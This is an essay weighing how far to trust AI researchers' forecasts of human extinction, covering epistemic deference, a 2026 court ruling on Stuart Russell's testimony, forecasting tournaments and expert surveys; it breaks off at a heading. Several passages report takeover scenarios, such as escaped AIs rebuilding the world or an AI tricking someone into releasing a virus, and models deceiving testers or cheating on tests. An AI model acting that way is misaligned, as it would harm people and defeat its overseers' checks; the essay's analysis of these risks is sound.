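Some writers outside academic philosophy go further than Zagzebski in asking people to set aside their own judgement. Gregory Lewis argued in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that in most cases a person should give "scarcely any attention" to the view she finds most persuasive and follow an idealised consensus of experts instead. He wrote that in virtually all cases her confidence in a belief should depend mainly on the balance of opinion among her equals and superiors on the question.

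A modest reader follows the balance of qualified opinion, in which Hubinger, the head of alignment science, is one person. If his estimate of the risk is well above the rest of the field's, modesty implies that both the reader and Hubinger himself should discount it. The word "idealised" is also hard to apply here, because for extinction it is unclear who belongs in the group, and whether an economist or a virologist counts for as much as someone who trains models.

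A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a shorter version of the essay, asked what follows if epistemologists reject strong modesty. Anyone who followed strong modesty consistently would then have to give it up. The objection works against modesty as a rule without exceptions, but it does little to weaken the milder claim that most people overrate the views they find convincing.

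Modesty causes a more practical problem when many people practise it at once. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* described unpublished simulations of a crowd guessing the weight of a cow. People guessed one after another, each combining what they saw with the average of the guesses so far. The more they relied on the average, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight.

Suppose the first person guesses from observation alone, and everyone after that gives 80% weight to the average guess so far and 20% to their own observation. After two people, the first person's observation makes up 90% of the crowd's average. After ten people it still makes up 67%, compared with 10% in a crowd that didn't defer. Deferring looks sensible to each person because it makes their guess more accurate than their own observation would have been. But the crowd's average loses most of what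 its members saw, and an outsider who hears ten similar numbers will think ten people judged the cow independently. A sequence in which people copy earlier opinions and so hide their own evidence is called a deference cascade.

In a 2026 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, AI forecasters argued about how far to defer to superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate past predictions. One contributor thought superforecasters' views on AI should have little influence on anyone's views. He also complained more broadly that if everyone keeps adjusting towards everyone else, people produce fewer new ideas, errors spread, and most people hold a less precise version of a belief that its originator could have explained. He wanted people to state the views they reached through their own reasoning, even if this made their statements less accurate on average.

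His critic replied that thinking for oneself does not protect against groupthink, because a person's circle influences which counterarguments she looks for and what she finds plausible to begin with. The critic also said that people often wrongly conclude from the lack of a clear expert that their own view deserves more weight, when the lack of one may only mean that the question is hard for everyone. It is somewhat circular to ignore forecasters because one finds their arguments bad, when the two sides dispute the quality of those arguments. The first contributor accepted that he was using his own views to dismiss the forecasters' views, but held that the quality of people's arguments is a legitimate test of whether to trust them.

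The critic suggested a compromise in which people argue from their own reasoning but act with some allowance for the possibility that others are right. In a public warning, a researcher would then give two numbers, one he reached alone and one he holds after listening to colleagues. Hubinger's "personally" doesn't show how much of his figure he worked out himself and how much he absorbed from colleagues, who may have absorbed theirs from him.

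### The missing scenario in Coxon's warning

Coxon's thread gave readers very little argument that could make his authority irrelevant. He wrote later in September that he needed to "work on" explaining how AI would end humanity, and Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* quotes his admission: "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Forlini complained that the thread was vague and offered no proof, and she quoted the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who pointed out that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company's practices. But she thought a warning with few details might make it easier for other researchers to speak without having to prove a case.

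A reader of the thread therefore had only the speaker's position to go on for the step from superintelligence to human extinction. Hubinger's reply added a more senior position and a number, but didn't explain how extinction would happen. The lack of an argument could count against the claim, since people who have a good argument usually give it, but only slightly, because a post on X is a poor place for a long argument and Coxon at least admitted the gap.

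"Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and formerly a safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN in an article that Scripps News republished. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. Hubinger's forecast does badly by this standard, because humanity's survival to 2036 wouldn't refute it and nobody would be left to score it after an extinction. Khlaaf's demand is too strict for single probabilities, since one dry day doesn't refute a 30% chance of rain. Weather forecasters meet it by making thousands of forecasts that others can score together, which no one can do for extinction. However, a researcher can make testable predictions about the steps toward that outcome, such as when AI systems will run a lab's research without human direction.

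Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the details don't matter, because an AI that had improved itself far beyond human ability would find methods people can't imagine. In his view, no list of scenarios could settle the matter. The reply has some merit, since a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which move will beat her. But she is sure because grandmasters have beaten beginners countless times and because skill decides chess games. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence, and the sceptics doubt that intelligence decides as much in the physical world as it does in chess.

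Soares also argued that if escaped AIs have any goal that more computers would help them achieve, and don't care about people, they will by default rebuild the world in a way that humans can't survive. A reader can examine this argument without knowing who Soares is, by asking whether an AI would have such goals, whether it could escape, and above all whether it could rebuild anything while people still controlled the factories.

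Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, disputed the last of these steps. He said that blueprints for chemical weapons are openly available, yet the weapons are rare because laws and law enforcement control the supply chains. He added that making a virus requires the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that one misplaced piece ruins the result. Khlaaf made a similar point about nuclear facilities, which are not connected to the public internet. By contrast, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI development, found it easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into building and releasing a virus, since scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run.

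Xing called the appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". But his own evidence is about obstacles that have stopped human criminals and states, and Soares claims that a superintelligence would not be limited as they are. The disagreement is about how much practical difficulty intelligence alone can overcome. A layperson can't settle it, but she can follow it, and she will learn more about the forecast that way than from the job titles of the people involved. Those titles would not settle the disagreement anyway, because Khlaaf has also worked on safety at a leading lab.

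### An expert's say-so in court

American courts have had to decide what an expert must add to his credentials before a jury may hear him. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, whose text Trial Magazine (2025) reproduces, "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education" can qualify a witness as an expert. That only gets him through the first stage. The side that calls him must also show that each of the following is more likely than not:

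- his specialised knowledge will help the jury or judge
- his testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- he has applied those methods reliably to the case

An amendment in December 2023 added the words "more likely than not" to the rule. The Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments* says the change was made because courts had widely misapplied the rule.

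The classic statement about an expert's say-so comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1997 decision in *GE v Joiner*. Joiner blamed his cancer on PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, and his experts relied on four studies of exposed workers. Researchers in two of the studies had been unwilling to suggest a link. The third study concerned a particular mineral oil, and the workers in the fourth had been exposed to many other possible carcinogens. The Court held that no rule obliges a judge to admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the *ipse dixit* of the expert", Latin for "he himself said it". ELR's *General Elec. Co. v. Joiner* summarises the ruling as allowing a court to find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

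In 2026 a court applied these standards to testimony about extinction from AI. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for abandoning the company's charitable mission, and his lawyers called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude him. The company called his views "speculative" and "alarmist" in its motion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, although Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. At a hearing on 13 March, Local News Matters reported, OpenAI accepted Russell's academic credentials but described his opinions as personal views. Its lawyer objected especially to a risk of 1% to 3% a year over ten years, which he attributed to Russell and said had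 no scientific basis. That amounts to a risk of 10% to 26% over the decade, and Hubinger's forecast falls in about the same range.

In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (25 March 2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found Russell qualified to discuss the power of AI, its risks and the incentives behind it because he had studied the field for nearly fifty years. She allowed his opinions that AI is a transformative technology, that it carries substantial risks without more work on how to control it, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue advanced AI despite the dangers. OpenAI had objected that the last opinion rested on "nothing more than Russell's say-so" and an anonymous news article. The judge answered that his experience was a sufficient basis, and noted that he had also cited the huge private investment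 in AI.

She excluded Russell's fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody addressed them adequately. Russell had cited other people's probabilities of human extinction, and Musk's side confirmed that he did not adopt them. She wrote that an expert may not act as a "conduit" for what others have said out of court. She added that, so far as the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as evidence.

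The judge objected to Russell passing on numbers that neither he nor anyone else in court could defend. She did not find that extinction was impossible or that he was unqualified to discuss it, so her ground was narrower than some headlines suggested. Musk's lawyer Steve Molo raised the matter again on 30 April and appealed to "many experts all over the world". NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports her reply that Russell could testify to the risks she had found credible. By then she also objected on grounds of relevance. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, a remark that Associated Press' *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026) also quotes. On the stand, Russell told the jury about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and the large advantage that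 would go to whichever company first built an AI that surpassed humans at many tasks.

In a December 2025 deposition quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell said that he couldn't tell where the widely quoted estimates came from. He took the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25% to be a best guess from everything Acemoglu understood. But Russell's own argument made little use of such figures. He thought that humanity would accept an extinction risk of about 1 in 100 million per year, and that nothing the experts had said suggested the true risk was anywhere near so low. Even if 10% in a decade were a thousand times too high, the remaining risk would be about a thousand times his limit. A reader who accepts that limit can therefore be very sceptical of Hubinger's figure and still think that the labs need to justify the risk.

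In the same order, the judge ruled on evidence much closer to Coxon's thread. Musk wanted to use a series of social media posts from May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he had left the company. The judge excluded them as hearsay (statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert) and found them irrelevant to the other purpose that Musk's lawyers proposed. Courts distrust hearsay largely because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made the statement, and readers of a thread on X generally can't do so either.

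A private reader doesn't have to be as strict as a judge, who must either admit an opinion or keep it out, and who worries that jurors will be frightened or overawed. The reader can give weak evidence a little weight. The distinction Gonzalez Rogers drew is still useful, though. Russell's years of watching AI companies were enough to support an opinion about their incentives, but not probabilities he had taken from other people. Hubinger's number is his own, so as a witness he would not just be passing on other people's estimates. Opposing counsel would still ask what data the 10% rests on and how he got from the data to the figure, and he explains neither in his post.

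## Whether lab researchers have the expertise the forecast needs

A researcher's job at an AI lab is good evidence that he has seen things outsiders haven't and that he understands AI systems, but it is poor evidence that he predicts events accurately, because labs hire people to build and study models regardless of their forecasting record.

### Access, technical skill and skill at prediction

A researcher who has spent the past month using an unreleased model can tell how well it works. He needs no special talent to learn this, and his knowledge starts to go out of date the day he leaves the lab, as Coxon's presumably did. Domain expertise is the skill to make sense of what one sees, and he keeps it when he changes employer. If two people read the same record of a training run, perhaps only the expert will notice that the model has learned to cheat on its tests.

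Forecasting skill is a demonstrated ability to give accurate probabilities for future events, and people can have it without being experts in the subject. The psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in a forecasting tournament for IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. In a class that Edge (2015) published, he said the team did far better than IARPA had thought possible. He credited the choice of forecasters, their discussions, their training, and an algorithm that made the group's combined forecasts more extreme. AI labs don't normally select or train their researchers in this way.

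Access, expertise and forecasting skill help with different parts of an extinction forecast. ("Base rates" in the table are the frequencies with which similar events have happened before.)

| Part of the forecast | What a lab researcher sees from inside | What AI expertise adds | What forecasting skill adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast capabilities grow | Results from unreleased models and plans for the next ones | A sense of which methods still have room to improve | Less overreaction to one good or bad month |
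| Whether alignment work succeeds | Failed methods and colleagues' private opinions | Judgement about whether a fix will work on stronger models | Base rates for how late research programmes run |
| How states and firms behave | The conduct of one company | Very little | Base rates from past crises, regulations and arms races |
| Physical routes to mass death | Tests of what models know about weapons | Little about disease, factories or supply chains | Little, since nothing comparable has happened |

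The probabilities of these steps multiply, so a large uncertainty about one of them carries through to the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher puts the chance of superintelligence by 2036 at 50%, the chance that alignment then fails at 40%, and the chance that a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone before the deadline at 50%. The overall risk is then 10%. Now suppose he is exactly right about superintelligence and alignment, but the chance of everyone dying could be anything from 1% to 90%. The overall risk could then be anything from 0.2% to 18%. His expertise is useful because it rules out a risk above 20%, but the highest possible risk is still 90 times the lowest.

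### When expert intuition deserves trust

Experts often can't explain how they reach a judgement, and sometimes other people should trust them anyway. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't describe how they did it. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, used cases like this to work out when such intuitions are reliable. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and others who judge well under pressure. They expected to disagree, but they settled on the same two conditions:

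- The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, which are signs that really do go with the outcome.
- The expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues.

Nurses can learn to recognize infection in sick infants because it has early signs and they soon find out whether they were right. Stock pickers have no such signs to learn from, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Practice can even worsen someone's judgment if the feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and his predictions usually came true.

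Much of an alignment researcher's work has signs that predict results and gives him feedback to learn from. He changes how a model learns, tests it, and finds out within days or weeks whether it still deceives its testers. After a few hundred such experiments, his hunch that a method will fail deserves respect even if he can't defend it. Someone forecasting extinction from AI has neither advantage. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so nobody can know which signs precede a disaster, and the forecaster will never get feedback to learn from.

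Kahneman and Klein found that professionals commonly have real skill in some parts of their work but not in others, which they called "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Experts don't necessarily notice when they move outside the areas where they are skilled, because a mistaken intuition feels the same as a sound one, so their confidence is a bad guide for listeners. Kahneman and Klein added that people become too confident when their evidence is flimsy but consistent, as it may be in an office where everyone has read the same arguments.

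This test applies to intuitions, but a person can also forecast from a theory. Physicists in the early 1940s had never seen an atomic explosion, yet they could calculate that one was possible. An AI researcher with a theory of comparable quality could also predict an unprecedented event, but he could publish the theory for others to check. Kahneman and Klein also counted it as a mark of real expertise to recognise that a situation is new and that old methods may not work. Hubinger's remark that nobody has a plan for superintelligence may well reflect this kind of expertise, but it supports his worry more than it supports any particular number.

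### What Tetlock found about political experts

The best-known evidence on expert prediction comes from Tetlock's study of political forecasts, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He followed 284 experts for almost twenty years. The Long Now Foundation (2007) counts 28,000 forecasts, and WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* counts more than 82,000 predictions. The larger figure probably counts each probability separately, since a typical question offered three possible outcomes. For example, an expert might have to divide ten points among the possibilities that a government would lose ground at the next election, hold its position or strengthen it.

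Tetlock scored the answers for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and for discrimination, which is how well the forecaster gives high probabilities to the events that happen and low ones to the rest. Collins summarises the results in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years of experience, but they barely beat a rule that gave every outcome a probability of one third. They did worse than a simple rule that recent trends would continue, and far worse than statistical models. They were no more accurate in their own speciality than outside it. Berkeley undergraduates, however, did much worse than the experts.

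How people thought affected their accuracy more than what they knew. Tetlock called people "hedgehogs" if they explained most things by one big idea and "foxes" if they combined many small ones and changed their minds readily. Foxes were more accurate. When events surprised them, they revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, while hedgehogs managed 19%. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, reports that hedgehogs did worse inside their own fields than outside them. A researcher who predicts humanity's fate from one idea about superintelligence has some of a hedgehog's habits, but so does an optimist who is sure that society always adapts to new technology.

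The main questions in Tetlock's study looked at most five years ahead, but writers often cite it as proof that long-range forecasting is hopeless. Kahneman and Klein drew that conclusion from it and called the task "simply impossible". Tetlock later objected that the study contained no data on whether longer forecasts were futile. In a small side project, he had asked some participants in 1988 and 1997 for forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 he could score them. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the results for two subjects: which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and which would see their borders change.

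Their main measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. On nuclear weapons, the specialists averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. On borders, the specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain. As forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy also fell about two and a half times faster on borders than on nuclear weapons.

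The nuclear result is encouraging for technical experts. A country needs years and specialised equipment to build a bomb, and people who study such programmes evidently learn something that still helps them forecast 25 years ahead. Everyone overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but the specialists did so less than the others, even though Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to exaggerate the danger because it made their own field look important. This is some evidence against dismissing alignment researchers on the ground that specialists always exaggerate the dangers they study.

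Tetlock and colleagues warned against relying heavily on these numbers. The 1988 group had 13 members, including four specialists, and the 1997 group had 34, including eleven specialists on nuclear weapons and nine on borders. The forecasters had little time, and their scale forced them to round small probabilities to 0% or 10%. Better evidence is scarce because, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out, a proper experiment on ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years. If the pattern holds for AI, a lab researcher's knowledge should help most with forecasting the growth of capabilities, which resembles a weapons programme, and much less with forecasting how governments respond, which resembles border changes.

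### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is a member, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 89 experts and 80 skilled forecasters, known as superforecasters, and asked them about human extinction. The experts' subjects included AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the two groups as having "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a later paper from the institute, cites evidence that superforecasters stay accurate for several years on geopolitical questions.

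Participants first made forecasts alone and then worked in teams, where they argued, revised their numbers and wrote down their reasons. The organisers paid prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so for long-range questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will say. They hoped that careful people trying to predict one another would converge on the best available answer.

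In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the AI results from a forecasting exercise they consider the best of its kind. The median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as much. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

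Scott Alexander explains in *The Extinction Tournament* that the organisers had expected the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgement to produce an agreed estimate. The two groups didn't reach one, and few participants changed their minds in months of argument. Some later complained that many teammates hardly took part and that the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions. One superforecaster guessed that about half of the disagreement about AI came from different views of how powerful it would become this century. That can't be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters still put the risk at only about 1% when the organisers told them to assume that AI would reach roughly human level by 2070. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to broader differences in how people see the world, which evidence about AI wasn't likely to change quickly.

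It isn't obvious which group's figure to adopt. The superforecasters had proven their skill, but on questions about elections and wars over a year or so. The experts knew more about AI, but 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a grave danger. "AI expert" was also a wider category than "lab researcher", so the 3% doesn't show what people at Anthropic or OpenAI would have said. Even so, the median AI expert gave a much lower figure than Hubinger did, for a period almost eight times as long, which suggests that knowledge of AI doesn't by itself lead to an estimate that high.

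### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, adds that both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, the typical participant did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was far more accurate than the typical individual's.

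Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the actual results on three tests for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
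| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were clearly less wrong than the superforecasters about AI, which is some evidence that knowing the field helps in predicting the pace of capabilities. But the experts also expected faster progress in green technology, and there they were more wrong. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because they expect all technology to advance quickly,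 and AI actually advanced quickly.

The institute also compared forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither people who fear extinction nor people who dismiss the danger can claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

Short-run accuracy is therefore a weak guide to who is right about extinction. Most things change slowly, so a forecaster can score well by predicting that they will go on as before, but extinction would be the largest possible break with the past. Someone who can predict a model's score on next year's mathematics test has shown that he understands how capabilities grow, but not that he understands armies or epidemics. Timing also distorts the comparison, because fast progress soon refutes a prediction of slow progress, while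 nobody can refute a prediction of extinction by 2036 before 2036.

Still, short-run accuracy is some evidence of long-run accuracy on the same subject. In Tetlock's long-range data, accuracy held up better over 25 years on nuclear weapons, where specialists already had an advantage over shorter periods, than on borders, where they had none. A lab researcher who has repeatedly and correctly predicted the abilities of the next two generations of models deserves more trust about the two after that.

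### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed AI scientists, industry figures, economists and superforecasters since June 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms a top-tenth professional at nearly all the non-physical work of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If it does arrive, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039.

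These dates fit poorly with a risk above 10% by 2036, but do not strictly contradict it. A superintelligence could appear in a lab before a cheap commercial system could do every desk job, and the question is about what a panel will agree on, which may lag behind events. But someone who accepts the panel's median and still puts the chance of extinction within the decade above 10% has to place most of that risk in the early part of the range.

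The survey panel also appears to have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Panelists were asked to forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It tracks how long a software task a model can complete 80% of the time, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. So most of the growth that the median forecaster expected by December had appeared by early May.

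Together with the results of the 2022 tournament, this suggests that people outside the labs have tended to underestimate AI progress, and lab researchers who say so deserve a hearing. The forecasters have begun to adjust. Among people who took both the 2025 and 2026 surveys, experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much. Superforecasters had also come to expect faster progress than experts did on METR's measure, with a median date of 2028 for eight-hour tasks, compared with 2030 for the experts.

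A panellist's answer is still not as good as a careful study. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. People who work on such forecasts full time also change their minds often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the researchers behind the scenario *AI 2027*, pushed back their dates for human-level AI during 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. Dates that move in both directions within a year and a half can't support a precise number, although good forecasters should respond to news.

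### Whether extinction probabilities are fit for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should give no weight to any of these probabilities of extinction, whoever produced them. They write that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by citing past cases, deriving it from a theory, or asking for trust in his own judgement. Insurers use past cases when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Astronomers use both observation and theory to estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, since they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. Narayanan and Kapoor call the probabilities of extinction from AI "feelings dressed up as numbers" because there is no set of similar cases and no theory of that quality, which leaves only personal judgement.

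A good track record might still justify trust in someone's judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't for very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who face events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same, except that she never goes below 1%, so she hugely exaggerates one-in-a-million dangers. This error affects only about one forecast in a hundred and barely worsens her score each time, so random variation in how the other events turn out hides it. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two forecast separate sets of events, each would need to make on the order of a trillion forecasts before their Brier scores showed which of them is better. With the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more severely, each would need about a hundred million.

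These large figures depend on how they set up the comparison. If both people forecast the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, the logarithmic score would usually identify the better forecaster after roughly a thousand questions. Researchers could therefore use questions about dam failures, coups or aircraft accidents to find out who exaggerates rare dangers in general. But they could not assemble a thousand events that resemble extinction from AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds for that forecast.

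They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. They argue that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then keep hearing the same belief from others in the field. They add that if anyone's estimates deserve weight, those of forecasting specialists do, since past research found domain experts less accurate. The institute's later scoring gives little support for ranking the specialists above the experts, because the two groups were equally accurate overall and the experts did better on AI.

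The best reply is that governments can't wait for well-founded frequencies. If a danger can occur only once, there will never be a frequency to measure, and leaving AI companies alone while waiting for one is also a choice. One reader of the essay objected that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. They say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

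Whether a government needs to know whose forecast is right depends on what the policy costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that it values each of eight billion lives at $1 million. A safety rule that costs $100 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is then worthwhile if the risk is above about 0.01%. The median superforecaster, the median AI expert and Hubinger would all support that rule, so the government wouldn't have to choose between their forecasts. A long halt to AI development that costs $50 trillion and removes half of the risk is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1.25%. The median AI expert and the median superforecaster would disagree about the halt, so the decision depends on a risk estimate that nobody can defend.

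Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position for a different reason. They favour policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible, and they think that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable opponents could accept. This is a good argument against a law whose only basis is that an expert said 10%. It is weaker as advice to a private listener, who doesn't have to justify her beliefs to anyone and may use a shaky estimate if she has no better one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers.

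Another reader pointed out that it is unclear whether a probability of doom accounts for human efforts to prevent it. An astronomer can state the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody intervenes. AI has no natural equivalent, since it exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable as part of making it useful. Two researchers who agree about every technical fact could give 5% and 30% because one expects governments to respond to warnings like Coxon's and the other does not.

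### Yudkowsky's record

In a 2022 post on an effective altruism forum, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, examined Eliezer Yudkowsky's track record. Yudkowsky had recently written as though humanity was almost certain to die soon. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about the danger from AI longer than anyone else and had developed many of the original arguments. But he listed earlier dramatic predictions about technology that Yudkowsky had made with too much confidence. As a young man, for example, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to kill everyone within a decade or so. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers.

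Critics replied that Garfinkel had chosen the examples to fit his case. He had himself called them "cherry-picked". He later wrote that he should have explained how he found them and either defended his conclusion more fully or dropped it. He would also have added caveats to one example or removed it. A list of one person's mistakes is weak evidence unless the reader knows how many predictions that person made and what a similar search would find in other people's records.

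One critic made the deeper objection that people who break new ground will make mistakes that cautious people avoid by never predicting anything bold, so a mixed record should be expected. On this view, Yudkowsky is among the best people to follow on which ideas deserve attention, and his exact probabilities matter less. Garfinkel answered that originality and good calibration are separate qualities. The first person to take a theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and may be too attached to it. He argued that by 2022 his readers already took the risk from AI seriously and needed to know whether it was nearer 5% or 99%.

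A newspaper reader who has never considered the danger from AI can reasonably let Yudkowsky or Hubinger persuade her that it deserves an hour of her time. But to estimate its probability, she needs someone whose past probabilities have matched events. If lab researchers published dated forecasts of the nearer steps toward that danger, she could trust each researcher on the steps he had forecast reliably.

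### Pioneers who disagree

The most eminent scientists in the field, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, were right about neural networks when most AI researchers favoured other methods. They kept working on the technology, which now underlies today's AI systems, through years of slow progress. Hinton helped to popularise backpropagation, the standard method for training these networks, and co-wrote the 2012 paper that started the current boom. LeCun led the Bell Labs project that trained a network to read handwritten cheques, and later headed AI research at Facebook. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could end humanity, but LeCun has long rejected the idea.

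*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a LessWrong essay, considers how much weight the pioneers' views on AI risk deserve. The writer's friend had doubted that AI was dangerous until Hinton spoke out in May 2023. The essay credits the pioneers with a bold and correct prediction, with two reservations. They backed neural networks largely because these resembled the brain, which may not be why the networks work so well, and like nearly everyone else they did not foresee how fast AI would advance in the following years. The essay adds that newer researchers know more about the details of current models. It concludes that the pioneers deserve more weight than most other sources, but that no individual deserves as much weight on this question as an expert would on most others, so the friend had changed his or her view too much.

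One commenter doubted the reservation about the brain, since the pioneers copied the brain because it was so capable, and they did end up with capable machines. But their success shows good judgement about how to build AI. Hinton and LeCun share that success, so a listener can't use it to decide which of them is right about extinction.

Suppose a listener knows only the standing of Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, and applies the alignment lead's invented likelihoods, 0.6 and 0.3, to each of them. If Hinton affirms the claim about the labs' evidence, her estimate again rises from 20% to 33%. It falls back to 22% when she learns that LeCun rejects the claim, and rises to 36% if she then hears that Bengio agrees with Hinton. This calculation assumes that the three reached their views independently. They were not entirely independent, since LeCun was once a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group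 and Bengio worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, so even the modest rise from 20% to 36% is probably too large.

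## Motives, sincerity and who chooses to speak

Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers of AI. People seldom give up a good job to say something they don't believe, so his resignation is evidence that he means what he says. But LeCun, who disagrees with him about those dangers, presumably means what he says too, and they can't both be right. Whether a speaker believes a warning is therefore a separate question from whether the warning is true.

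### What a costly statement shows

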